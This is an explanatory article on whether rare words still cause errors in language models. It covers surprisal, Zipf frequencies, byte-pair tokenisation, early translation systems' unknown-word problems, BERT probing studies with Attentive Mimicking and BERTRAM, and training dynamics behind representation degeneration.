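# Rare words and language models: does infrequent vocabulary still cause errors?

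## What is a rare word to a language model?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large ones. A model learns words from how often they occur in its training text and which words surround them. Most words in any language occur rarely, and neural language models of the 2010s handled these words badly. Researchers have proposed two causes: the training text held too few examples of each word, and the software that prepares text for the model cut rare words into pieces. How far the problem persists in the models of 2025 and 2026 depends partly on which words count as rare and partly on the task.

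### Prediction, surprisal and loss

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. At each position, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. This is called next-token prediction. To write a reply, a chatbot's software repeatedly runs the model, draws one token according to the probabilities and adds it to the text.

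Researchers score a prediction by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a model has processed "The band" and the text continues "played a slow dirge", with one token per word. If the model gave the four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.001, their surprisals are 1.61, 0.69, 3.91 and 6.91 nats. The average, 3.28 nats, is the model's loss on the passage. If the passage had ended in "song" instead of "dirge", and the model had given "song" a probability of 0.3, the last surprisal would have been 1.20 nats and the loss 1.85. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the loss over an enormous amount of text.

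High surprisal on a rare word is not in itself a mistake. Writers mention slow songs more often than slow dirges, so even an ideal predictor would give "dirge" a low probability.

### Zipf's law and the Zipf scale

Word frequencies are extremely uneven and roughly follow Zipf's law. Under this law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank in a list ordered from most to least common, or f(r) ≈ f(1)/r. The second word should occur half as often as the first, and the thousandth a thousandth as often. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf described the pattern in the 1930s, though Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, trace it to Estoup, who published it in 1916. Nobody has derived the law rigorously, and it fits poorly at both ends. The most common words occur more often than it predicts. The frequencies of the rarest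 words are erratic, because many words appear only once in a given corpus (a body of text) and which ones do depends largely on chance.

As a result, a small number of words make up most text, while most words appear rarely. Kim (2025) found in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* that the 2,500 most common words made up about 75% of each of two large web corpora.

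To place a single word, researchers use the Zipf scale, which Marc Brysbaert proposed: the base-10 logarithm of the word's occurrences per billion words. A value of 3 means once per million words, and each step down means ten times rarer. The usual source of values is a free database. Speer, in *wordfreq*, combined counts from Wikipedia, film subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter and Reddit, dropping for each word the sources that gave the highest and lowest frequency and averaging the rest. Four of its values:

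| Word | Zipf value | Occurs about once in | Surprisal from frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 7.73 | 19 words | 2.9 nats |
| word | 5.26 | 5,500 words | 8.6 nats |
| frequency | 4.36 | 44,000 words | 10.7 nats |
| zipf | 1.49 | 32 million words | 17.3 nats |

The last column connects the scale to surprisal. A predictor that uses only word frequencies would give a word of Zipf value *z* a probability of 10^(*z* − 9), which is a surprisal of 2.30 × (9 − *z*) nats, so each step down the scale adds 2.3 nats. A real model also uses context, but the difference between common and rare words remains large. In one of Kim's runs, a small model with 85 million parameters averaged 3.8 nats on the 2,500 most common words and 10.2 nats on the 20,000 rarest. Those averages correspond to probabilities of roughly 1 in 47 and 1 in 27,000.

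A common cutoff for "rare" is a Zipf value of about 3, or once per million words. Starting from "the" at 7.73, Zipf's law puts a word of that frequency at roughly rank 54,000. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested models on 429 words such as *pusillanimous*, *gasconade* and *recondite*, with a median Zipf value of 2.34, or once in 4.6 million words. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) used two bands of rare words. Sentences in the upper band (2.4 to 3.2) include the words *lauded* and *widower*, and sentences in the lower band (1.2 to 2.2) include *songster* and *bhikkhuni* (a Buddhist nun).

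Speer's English list omits words that occur less than once per 100 million words, so a lookup returns 0 for both extremely rare words and invented ones. Singh and colleagues had six words that returned 0 and had to confirm in dictionaries that they were real. The list also has no data after about 2021. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer says the updates ended because text written by language models now fills much of the web and skews word frequencies. Speer's example is "delve", which ChatGPT used far more than people ever had.

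A word's rarity in the language at large can differ from its rarity in one model's training text. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) sorts the words of a 100-million-word training corpus by how often they occur. *Codify* and *yammer* appear once, but *typing* and *decorating*, which few readers would call rare, appear fewer than 32 times. Most developers of large models keep their training text private, so Zipf values calculated from other text serve as a stand-in.

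### How a tokeniser cuts up words

A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens, using a fixed list that developers draw up before they train the model. Nearly all modern models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) or something based on it, according to *MinGram* (Land, 2026). In August 2026, *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026) still described OpenAI's tokeniser as a BPE program. BPE began in 1994 as a way of compressing files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to words so that a translation system could handle words missing from its vocabulary.

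The procedure starts with single characters as the only tokens. It counts every pair of adjacent tokens within the words of a corpus, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and counts again. Each round adds one token to the list, and the developer decides how many rounds to run.

Sennrich and colleagues gave a toy corpus small enough to work through by hand, in which *low* appears five times, *lower* twice, *newest* six times and *widest* three times. A dot marks the end of a word. At first, three pairs (e+s, s+t and t+·) tie at nine occurrences, because *newest* contributes six of each and *widest* three. The published code breaks the tie by taking the first pair it reaches.

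| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | *newest* | *widest* | *low* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | n e w e s t · | w i d e s t · | l o w · |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | n e w es t · | w i d es t · | l o w · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | n e w est · | w i d est · | l o w · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | n e w est· | w i d est· | l o w · |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | n e w est· | w i d est· | lo w · |

Four more rounds create *low*, *ne*, *new* and *newest·*. The most common word in the corpus is now a single token, while *widest*, half as common, still takes four (*w*, *i*, *d* and *est·*). The word *lowest* never occurred in the corpus, but the tokeniser can still represent it as *low* + *est·*.

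Real tokenisers do the same thing with far longer lists. In *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, Sanders (2022) shows that OpenAI's GPT-4 tokeniser keeps "great" whole, together with the space before it, but splits *antidisestablishmentarianism* into ant, idis, establish, ment, arian and ism. The first cut divides the prefix *anti-* because BPE follows the frequency of letter sequences, not their meaning. Land's BPE tokeniser, with 32,768 learned tokens, split *spaceship* into sp, aces and hip, and *ultramodern* into ult, ram, od and ern. Kim found that a list of 24,000 tokens was enough to keep nearly all of the 2,500 most common words whole. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb for English that one token is about three quarters of a word.

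Splitting a word into several tokens is called fragmentation. The probability of a fragmented word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each conditioned on the pieces before it, so the word's surprisal is the sum of their surprisals. Researchers disagree about whether fragmentation harms a model's understanding of the word.

### Rare words, rare tokens and rare facts

A tokeniser's vocabulary size is the number of distinct tokens on its list. Despite the name, it has little to do with how many words a model can use. The models that Singh and colleagues tested had vocabulary sizes between 32,000 and 262,000, and each can represent any English word.

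A rare word may therefore consist of common tokens. *Antidisestablishmentarianism* hardly ever appears, but *establish* and *ism* appear often, so a model gets plenty of training on them. A common word can also leave behind a rare token. Sennrich and colleagues mention *safeguar*, a token that BPE created on the way to *safeguard*. The full word was common enough to get its own token, which replaced *safeguar* everywhere in the training text and left the shorter token with a count of zero.

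Tokens also go unused because developers often build the tokeniser from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a string can be frequent in the first and almost absent from the second. *ArticlePubMedGoogle*, apparently a run of link labels from web pages, is on the token lists of two of the tokenisers that Land compared. On the BPE list, Land counted 172 tokens that appeared less than once per ten million in the training text of a small model. The audit in *Reversible Foundations* (2026), an account of training a large model, found that a large group of tokens on a list of 131,072 never occurred, including the native digits of several Indic scripts.

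Such undertrained tokens can make a model's output erratic or incoherent. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers set during training, and *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains that a token with too few occurrences never acquires a meaningful embedding. The problem comes from a mismatch between the token list and the training corpus. It can affect strings that are not words at all, and it is poor evidence about how models handle a rare word like *recondite*.

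A fact can be rare even when the names and other words in a question about it are common, because the two names it connects seldom appear together. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) took questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Models answered better when there were more such documents. The number of documents mentioning only one of the two was a weaker predictor, and it did not track accuracy at all for pairs that appeared together in fewer than five documents.

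Obscure subjects are still a problem for language models. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports factuality scores for longer texts by GPT-5, released in 2025, of 0.74 to 0.88 on popular subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 on obscure ones. These scores measure knowledge of subjects rather than of rare words, and a model can lack facts about an obscure river but still define *pusillanimous* correctly. The two are easily confused because the literature uses "long tail" for everything infrequent. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, defines its subject as a broad class of low-frequency information.

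### Four ways of handling a rare word

Even with rarity pinned down, "handling" a rare word can mean at least four things, and researchers test them in different ways.

Surprisal directly measures only how well a model predicts a word. For *dirge*, it is calculated from the probability the model gave the word at the point where a writer used it.

A model can use a rare word in a fluent sentence without knowing what it means. The usual test of whether it knows the meaning is to ask for a definition. Singh and colleagues found that Granite-4.0-H-1B, a small open model, correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. They then tested a quantised version, which saved memory by storing each parameter in about 2.6 bits instead of 16. This version answered that *dirge* was not a recognised English word and might be a misspelling of "dire". Asked to write sentences containing the word, it still produced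 "We decided to take a dirge through Europe", which is fluent but misuses the word. The prompt had supplied the word, so this was easier than coming up with it unaided. A model can also know a word only partly. Singh and colleagues borrow from research on human readers the distinction between breadth, the number of words a person knows at least something about, and depth, how well the person understands any one of them.

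A reader may be able to apply grammar to a rare word while knowing little of its meaning. Someone who has never seen the noun *bhikkhuni* can tell that "these bhikkhuni's" is an unlikely way to begin a sentence about several of them. Researchers test models with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not. White and Arase pair "All fitters are lauded by most laymen" with a version that replaces *lauded* with *toiled*, which is unacceptable because *toil* can't take a fitter as its object. The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Rare words make both sentences improbable, but that need not affect the result. Suppose the log-probabilities are −30 and −33 for a pair in common words and −60 and −63 for a pair in rare ones. The second pair is much less probable, but the model still favors the acceptable sentence by the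 same 3 nats.

A model may also have to reason correctly about a question that contains a rare word, whether or not the answer depends on that word's meaning. If a costermonger has twelve apples and sells five, the model can work out that seven are left without knowing that a costermonger sells fruit from a barrow. To answer whether a widower has ever been married, it has to know what "widower" means. A wrong answer to the first question would suggest that the unfamiliar word had disrupted the arithmetic, whereas a wrong answer to the second might only mean that the model did not know the definition.

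## What did earlier models get wrong with rare words?

Until about 2016, most neural models for translation and text prediction used a fixed list of whole words. Computing a probability for every listed word at each step was slow, so developers usually kept only the 30,000 to 80,000 most frequent words. Real text contains far more. Sennrich and colleagues counted 1.75 million distinct word forms in the 100 million words of German they used to train a translation system. Developers replaced every word missing from the list with the same "unknown" symbol, so the model had no way to distinguish an unlisted surname from an unlisted disease by the symbol alone.

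### One symbol for every missing word

*Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from an English-to-French system that could output only words on a fixed list, or a symbol for an unknown word, shown here as □. The English sentence reported that "the ecotax portico in Pont-de-Buis" (a toll gantry in Brittany) was taken down on a Thursday morning. The system produced "Le □ de □ à □ … a été pris le jeudi matin", roughly "The □ of □ at □ … was taken on Thursday morning". The grammar is fine, but a reader can't tell what the sentence is about. The human translator's verb, *démonté* (dismantled), was also missing from the list, and the system used the common word *pris* (taken) instead. When the list held 40,000 French words, the test sentences had an average of 1.33 unlisted words each.

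Translation scores were much lower when sentences contained unknown words. The usual score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation's words and short phrases match those of a human translation. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) tested models limited to 30,000 words in each language, with all other words treated as unknown. The main model scored 13.9 on all test sentences but 23.5 on those without unknown words. Some of that difference came from length, because long sentences are more likely to contain an unknown word and the model translated long sentences badly anyway. Among sentences of 10 to 20 words, the scores were 21.0 and 27.0. For Moses, an older program that looks up phrases in a table of translations, the corresponding scores were 32.0 and 35.4, a smaller gap.

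To fix this, Luong and colleagues trained the system to mark each unknown symbol with the position of the source word it stood for. A second program then looked that word up in a dictionary, or copied it unchanged if the dictionary had no entry. This raised BLEU by up to 2.8 points overall, and by 4.8 points on the 500 sentences with the most unlisted words. Wrong positions led to wrong translations. In one case the system pointed to "was" instead of "abandoning", which made the French translation mean that the Mozambican party Renamo was the 1992 peace accord.

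Models that only predicted text had the same limitation, and the standard test hid it. Merity, Xiong and colleagues pointed out in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016) that the usual version of the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, had a vocabulary of 10,000 words and replaced 4.8% of the text with an unknown symbol. A model could reach a low loss on it without ever predicting a truly rare word. Their replacement, WikiText-103, had a vocabulary of 267,735 words and left out 0.4% of the text. They also let their model copy any of the preceding 100 words, which reduced surprisal most on the rarest words. It could repeat *Rosenthal*, a name that occurred three times in the training text, if the name had appeared shortly before. However, a model can copy a name without knowing anything about it.

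Models also mistranslated some rare words that were on the list. *Incorporating Discrete Translation Lexicons into Neural Machine Translation* (Arthur, Neubig and Nakamura, 2016) describes an English-to-Japanese system that translated "I come from Tunisia" as "I'm from Norway". The paper attributes such errors to embeddings, which let a model treat similar words similarly but can also lead it to confuse them. On travel conversations, the system produced only 17% of the rare words (those with fewer than eight occurrences) in the human translations. Raising the probability of each word's likely translations, using a lexicon that a program had extracted from the training text, increased the figure to 50%. On Wikipedia articles about Kyoto, the same method increased it only from 18% to 19%.

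### Splitting words instead of replacing them

Sennrich and colleagues removed the need for the unknown symbol by using byte-pair encoding, which let a system read and write almost any word as a series of pieces. They expected this to work because most rare words in their German text had usable parts. Of 100 words outside the 50,000 most common, 56 were compounds, 21 were names, and 11 were loanwords or words with a regular ending.

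They compared three kinds of system by F1, a score that combines the share of a system's words that were correct with the share of reference words it produced. "Rare" here means outside the 50,000 most common words in the training text, and "unseen" means absent from it.

| System | German, rare | German, unseen | Russian, rare | Russian, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown symbol | 20.4% | 0% | 25.2% | 0% |
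| Unknown symbol plus dictionary | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 6.6% |
| Split words | 41.8% | 33.6% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

Copying unseen words worked well for German, because many of them were names and the two languages share an alphabet. Russian uses a different alphabet, and there the system that split words did much better than the one that used a dictionary.

Splitting words into pieces could work even when the pieces were not units of meaning. For "health research institutes", the dictionary system left out "health", while the system with split words correctly built *Gesundheitsforschungsinstitute* from Gesundheits, forsch, ungsin and stitute. Words without usable parts were harder. "Asinine situation" became *Asinin-Situation*, which looks like German but isn't, instead of the correct *dumme Situation*.

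Another comparison by Sennrich and colleagues bears on the two proposed causes of the rare-word problem. One system stored the 500,000 most common German words whole, while another stored only the first 50,000 whole and split the rest into pairs of letters. The first system's accuracy fell steeply towards rank 500,000, where words had occurred only twice in training. Beyond that rank it also used letter pairs, and its accuracy recovered. The second system's accuracy was more stable throughout. Sennrich and colleagues' explanation was that a letter pair occurs far more often than the rare words that contain it, so splitting words made up for a shortage of examples.

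In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared a neural German-to-English system, which split words into parts, with a system of the older phrase-based kind. Both systems scored 34.5 BLEU. For each German word, Koehn and Knowles checked whether the English words each system produced for it appeared in the human translation.

| German word's occurrences in training | Neural system | Phrase-based system |
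|---|---|---|
| All words | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| Once | 52.2% | 48.6% |
| Never | 60.1% | 53.2% |

The neural system was therefore better than the phrase-based one on the rarest words, contrary to what many researchers believed at the time. Both still did much worse on those words than on average. Words seen once in training were harder than words never seen, probably in part because the two groups contained different kinds of words. The first 100 unseen words included 12 numbers, which a system can usually copy, and 7 adjectives and verbs. The first 100 words seen once included 4 numbers and 16 adjectives and verbs. German adjectives and verbs take many endings, and both systems translated them less accurately than nouns at most frequencies.

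The neural system's mistakes were also harder to notice. When translating a German clause meaning that the police closed in on a man, it split the unseen verb *einkesselte* into ein, kes, sel and te and wrote "police stabbed him". The phrase-based system left the German verb in the English sentence, so any reader would see the mistake.

### What did BERT know about rare words?

Translation accuracy is an indirect measure of whether a model has learned a word's meaning. For example, both of Koehn and Knowles's systems handled the surname *Elabdellaoui* correctly by passing it through unchanged. *Rare Words* (Schick and Schütze, 2020; first released in 2019) tested meaning more directly, using BERT, which Google introduced in 2018. BERT was trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, so the test could present each question as a sentence with a gap, without further training.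 For "A lime is a ___", BERT's most probable answers were *lime*, *lemon* and *fruit*. For "A kumquat is a ___", they were *noun*, *horse* and *dog*.

Their dataset, WNLaMPro, has about 21,800 entries. Most come from WordNet, a database of relations between English words. Each entry has a keyword, a relation and a set of acceptable answers. The relations are opposites, categories (a lingonberry is a fruit), words of the same general kind (a samosa and a pizza) and misspellings. A program created the misspellings by inserting, deleting or swapping letters in common words. Every acceptable answer is a single token in BERT's vocabulary, so a low score can't be due to the answer being hard to produce.

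A keyword is rare if it occurs fewer than 10 times in a copy of Wikipedia, medium if it occurs 10 to 99 times, and frequent if it occurs at least 100 times. The copy has slightly under a billion words, so rare keywords have Zipf values below about 1, medium ones between 1 and 2, and frequent ones above 2. These limits are much stricter than the usual cutoff of 3. More than half of the rare words that Singh and colleagues used in 2026 would fall in the range that Schick and Schütze called frequent.

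An entry scored 1 if BERT's most probable answer was acceptable, 1/2 if the second was the first acceptable one, 1/10 if it was the tenth, and 0 if there was none in the top hundred. The average of these scores is the mean reciprocal rank. Each relation had several phrasings, and only the best result counted, so that BERT would not lose points for an awkward sentence. The smaller version of BERT scored as follows:

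| Relation | Rare | Medium | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 0.149 | 0.089 | 0.390 |
| Category | 0.276 | 0.327 | 0.416 |
| Same general kind | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.294 |
| Misspelling | 0.020 | none | none |
| All entries | 0.112 | 0.234 | 0.348 |

The last row weights each relation by its number of entries. This exaggerates the drop from medium to rare words, because misspellings account for 2,880 of the 6,072 rare entries and the other bands have none. Without misspellings, the rare score is about 0.195, and most of the decline is between frequent and medium words. Opposites don't follow the pattern, but they have only 41 rare and 59 medium entries.

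The decline was still clear. On questions about words of the same general kind, BERT's first acceptable answer most often ranked between 64th and 128th when the keyword had at most 256 occurrences. Above 256 occurrences, that answer ranked in the top 16 more than half the time. The larger version of BERT scored higher in every band (0.143, 0.264 and 0.395) but showed much the same decline.

Schick and Schütze attributed some of the failures to fragmentation. BERT's tokeniser split *unicycle* into un, ic, y and cle, which hides both *uni-* and *cycle*. But they noted that some words have no meaningful parts. BERT's answers for *salsify*, a root vegetable, included *cocktail* and *toilet*, and no way of splitting the word would reveal that it is a plant.

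### Attentive Mimicking and one-token approximation

To fix this, they gave BERT a new embedding for each rare word, computed with Attentive Mimicking, a method they had developed for older models that had one embedding per word. The method grew out of an observation in Schick and Schütze (2018), *Learning Semantic Representations for Novel Words*, that a new word's meaning is sometimes clear only from its spelling, as with *unemployable*, and sometimes only from its context, as when a sentence explains that a cardigan is a knitted jacket. For *pomelo*, both give weak hints, since the word resembles *pomegranate* and *melon*, and the sentence around it compares it with a grapefruit.

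The method computes one embedding from each source and combines them:

1. It breaks the word into short overlapping strings of letters, such as *pom*, *ome* and *mel*, each with a learned embedding. Their average is the spelling embedding, *f*.
2. It collects sentences that contain the word and averages the embeddings of the other words in each sentence.
3. It takes a weighted average of the sentences to get the context embedding, *c*. A sentence receives more weight if it resembles the others. If six of ten sentences are about sport, for example, the word probably has to do with sport, and the other four count for less.
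4. It combines the two as α*Ac* + (1 − α)*f*. *A* is a learned matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the method computes afresh for each word, so that it can rely on whichever source is more informative.

Schick and Schütze trained the method on words that occurred at least 100 times, which already had good embeddings. The method learned to mimic each embedding by reconstructing it from the word's spelling and a sample of sentences containing the word. Training reduced the squared distance between the reconstruction and the original. Once trained, the method can be applied to rare words.

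Both spelling and context contributed. In their 2018 study, Schick and Schütze gave the method one defining sentence for each of 300 test words, then ranked about 259,000 words by how close their embeddings were to the one it reconstructed. The correct word had a median rank of 49 when the method used both sources, 184 with context alone and 404.5 with spelling alone. *Attentive Mimicking* (Schick and Schütze, 2019) added the weighting of sentences. In its example, the invented word *petfel* stood for a blend of saxophone and harmonica. A sentence that listed a petfel and wind chimes among assorted instruments got a weight of 0.31, while one that only doubted whether anyone would play a petfel like that again got 0.19.

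The method learns by copying good word embeddings, but BERT has embeddings only for tokens, so it has one for each of the four pieces of *unicycle* and none for the whole word. One-token approximation supplies the missing embedding. It places the word's pieces between two random words, runs BERT and records the internal numbers that BERT computes for the surrounding tokens at every layer. It then replaces the pieces with a single embedding *v* and adjusts *v* to bring the new numbers as close as possible to the recorded ones. Specifically, it minimises the sum of ‖*h*(pieces) − *h*(*v*)‖² over all layers, surrounding tokens and contexts, where *h* stands for the internal numbers BERT computes. Schick and Schütze adjusted *v* 4,000 times for each word.

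Replacing every split keyword in the dataset with its approximation hardly changed BERT's scores, which confirmed that the approximation worked. The result doesn't show that splitting the words was harmless, because the approximation copies BERT's interpretation of the pieces, including its mistakes.

With embeddings from Attentive Mimicking, the smaller BERT's score rose from 0.112 to 0.251 on rare words and from 0.234 to 0.267 on medium words. About four fifths of the improvement on rare words came from misspellings, where the score rose from 0.020 to 0.254. Excluding misspellings, the rare-word score rose from about 0.195 to 0.248. The new embeddings were worse than BERT's own on frequent words, so Schick and Schütze recommended using them only for rare words.

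The method used less than a billion words of Wikipedia, while BERT's training text had 3.3 billion words, including a larger version of Wikipedia. Most of these rare words therefore probably appeared at least as often in BERT's training text. This suggests that the text contained more information about rare words than BERT's training extracted from it.

### BERTRAM

Attentive Mimicking ignored the order of words in a sentence and combined spelling and context only in its last step. *BERTRAM* (Schick and Schütze, 2019) replaced the averaging with BERT. In the best version, BERT receives the spelling embedding, a colon, and then a sentence with the rare word blanked out, much like a dictionary entry. Every layer can then use the spelling and the sentence to interpret each other. The method still weights the results from several sentences as before.

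On the probing task, BERTRAM raised the smaller BERT's score on rare words to 0.269, slightly above the 0.251 with Attentive Mimicking. The difference was much larger on medium-frequency words, where the score was 0.367 with BERTRAM and 0.267 with Attentive Mimicking. Medium-frequency words come with more sentences, so a better way of reading those sentences makes more difference.

To find out whether better embeddings also led to more correct answers, Schick and Schütze adapted three existing tests so that rare words mattered. In MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In AG's News, it must identify the topic of a news item, and in DBPedia, the kind of thing a text describes. From each test, they took texts that the model had classified correctly and replaced words it needed to get the answer right with rare synonyms or misspellings. These replacements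 appeared fewer than 100 times in Wikipedia and a collection of books. "Laundry" became "washables", and a "japanese actor" became a "nipponese histrion".

The tests used the smaller version of BERT and the larger version of RoBERTa, which has a similar design to BERT but was trained on roughly ten times as much text. The models received the word's ordinary pieces, then a slash, then BERTRAM's embedding.

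| Test | BERT | BERT with BERTRAM | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with BERTRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 50.5% | 56.4% | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| AG's News | 56.5% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 64.6% |
| DBPedia | 49.3% | 65.7% | 65.5% | 71.9% |

Each model had classified all of its own test texts correctly before the replacements. After a change of one to three words in a typical text, BERT got about half of its texts wrong. Rare words would cause far fewer errors in ordinary use, because the test includes only texts whose classification depended on the replaced words. Some replacements were also words that few writers would choose. The two models had different test texts, so their scores are only loosely comparable.

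BERTRAM helped in all six cases. BERT's score on DBPedia reached 74.2% when BERTRAM could also use sentences from the test texts, without their labels. This added at most three sentences for more than 90% of the rare words, so a few extra examples helped a lot.

### From BERT to later models

By 2020, researchers had shown that rare words lowered accuracy in translation, questions about meaning and text classification, but they had not separated the effect of having few examples from the effect of splitting words into pieces. BERTRAM, for instance, both made better use of the available sentences and gave each split word a single embedding, so its gains could have come from either change. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) came closer to separating the two effects by using BERT-like models with whole-word vocabularies. On medium-frequency words from a question-answering dataset, the top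 answer from the model with a 500,000-word vocabulary was right 35.7% of the time, compared with 25.2% for BERT. The whole-word model's accuracy still fell as words became rarer, so splitting can't have been the only cause of errors.

RoBERTa was an early sign that BERT's results might not carry over to models trained on more text. On the probing task, it scored 0.270 on rare words and 0.275 on medium ones without BERTRAM, while the larger BERT scored 0.143 and 0.264. Schick and Schütze did not report RoBERTa's misspelling scores separately, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to meaning. Later models were trained on much more text. A word with a Zipf value of 1 would occur about 33 times in a text the size of BERT's training set and about 100,000 times in ten trillion words, the scale now used to train large models.

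These studies also tested models under a restriction that no longer applies. BERT had to answer from what it had learned in training, with only a short sentence around the word. *Dict-BERT* (2021) improved scores on the same probing dataset by adding dictionary definitions of rare words to the training input. The user of a current chatbot can paste a definition into the prompt without retraining the model, and the tests on BERT don't measure how well a model would then use the word.

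## Why is a word seen seldom in training learned badly?

The simplest explanation for the rare-word problem is a shortage of examples. But a word can be rare in two senses. Its relative frequency is its share of all text, which the Zipf scale measures. Its absolute frequency is the number of times it occurs in one model's training text. Training on more text increases a word's absolute frequency but not its relative frequency, so whether more text would reduce the errors depends on which of the two causes them.

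### How many examples does a model get?

A word with a Zipf value of *z* should occur about *N* × 10^(*z* − 9) times in a text of *N* words. For a small research corpus, BERT's training text and a current large corpus, that gives:

| Zipf value | 100 million words | 3.3 billion words (BERT) | 10 trillion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3,300 | 10 million |
| 2 | 10 | 330 | 1 million |
| 1 | 1 | 33 | 100,000 |
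| 0 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 10,000 |

The table's counts are accurate only if a word makes up the same share of all three corpora, and in practice the share varies. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, where the name of an obscure plant could easily be several times more common than on the web. Rare words also come in clusters. The 33 occurrences might come from four articles, and many of the 100,000 might come from copies of the same page. Even so, these differences are unlikely to cancel out the gap in size, because the largest corpus has 3,000 times as many words as BERT's.

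*TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) argues that relative frequency still matters when the absolute numbers are large. It calculates that over 200 billion training tokens, the embedding of a token that occurs once in 120 million would get about 1,660 updates, and that of one of the most common tokens 1.66 billion, a million times as many. These figures actually count occurrences, which exaggerates the difference in updates, because a model adjusts its parameters only once per batch of text. With the paper's batches of 16,384 tokens, there would be only 12 million adjustments, so the common token would get about 7,000 times as many updates as the rare one.

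Jaiswal and colleagues found that rare tokens had smaller embeddings (the numbers in them were closer to zero) in a model with a billion parameters, and that the difference grew during training. A small embedding isn't itself a wrong prediction. To address the problem, they gave every layer of the model access to additional embeddings of the current token. This reduced the loss in all ten of their frequency groups, including the most common tokens, so the improvement doesn't show that rarity was the problem.

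### What does one prediction change?

A model has two lists of numbers for each token. The input embedding represents the token when it appears in the text so far, and the output vector determines how probable the token is as the next one. Many models save memory by using the same numbers for both, which is called weight tying. Without tying, the input embedding gets a training signal only when the token appears in the text, while the output vector gets one at every position, whatever token comes next.

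To make a prediction, the model condenses the context into a list of numbers **h**, the hidden state. The score of token *i* is the dot product of its output vector **w**ᵢ with **h**: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The score is high when the two lists, treated as arrows, point in similar directions. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(**w**ᵢ·**h**) / Σⱼ exp(**w**ⱼ·**h**)

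If the token that actually comes next is *y*, the loss is

*L* = −ln *p*_y = −**w**_y·**h** + ln Σⱼ exp(**w**ⱼ·**h**)

The gradient shows how the loss changes as **w**ᵢ changes. The first term contributes −**h** if *i* is the correct token and nothing otherwise. The second term contributes *p*ᵢ**h** in either case. Together they give

∂*L*/∂**w**ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ − 1[*y* = *i*]) **h**

where 1[*y* = *i*] is 1 if token *i* is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training moves **w**ᵢ a small step in the opposite direction. The correct token's vector therefore moves towards the hidden state, with a strength of 1 − *p*ᵢ, and every other token's vector moves away from it, with a strength equal to that token's probability.

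Suppose a model gives "dirge" a probability of 0.001 after "The band played a slow". If the next word is "dirge", training pulls the word's vector towards this context with a strength of 0.999. If the next word is "song", training pushes the vector of "dirge" away with a strength of 0.001. Each push is weak, but a rare token gets millions of pushes for every pull.

The pushes are strongest relative to the pulls early in training. An untrained model gives all tokens about the same probability, which is 0.00002 if there are 50,000 of them. A token that occurs once in ten million positions gets one pull with a strength of about 1 and, over all those positions, pushes with a combined strength of 200. Its vector moves away from the average context, as do those of all other rare tokens.

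The pushes weaken as the token's probability falls. Their total strength equals that of the pulls once the model's average probability for the token matches the token's true frequency. By then the model has learned how rare the token is, which is useful. Learning where the token belongs is harder because most of that information comes from the pulls, which are few.

This derivation is about tokens, and most of the research below also counts tokens. When the tokeniser splits a rare word into common pieces, the output vectors for those pieces are well trained, but the model has had little training on that sequence. Vocabulary size affects how many words are split this way.

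### Why rare tokens end up with similar vectors

If all rare tokens move away from the same contexts, their vectors should become similar. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, found this in an English-to-German translation model with weight tying. Almost any two of its word embeddings pointed in somewhat similar directions, so together they filled only a narrow cone, a problem the paper calls representation degeneration. Embeddings from Word2Vec, an older method that learns word vectors without a full language model, spread out in all directions. A model whose embeddings are all similar is less able to represent differences in meaning.

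Gao and colleagues first analysed a token that never occurs, so training only pushes its vector away from hidden states and never pulls it towards them. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling however far the token's vector moves in that direction. Such a direction exists exactly when all the hidden states lie on one side of some plane through zero. They argue that this is almost always true in models that use layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step.

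They then proved that, under certain conditions, the best vector for a very rare token is close to the best vector for one that never occurs. Two rare words with unrelated meanings can therefore end up with vectors that are close together. The proof keeps the rest of the model fixed and assumes the loss has a convenient shape, so it describes a tendency that a real training run need not follow.

Adding a penalty for similar embeddings improved English-to-German translation by 1.08 BLEU points and German-to-English translation by 0.93 points. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that this penalty can't rule out degeneration in all conditions.

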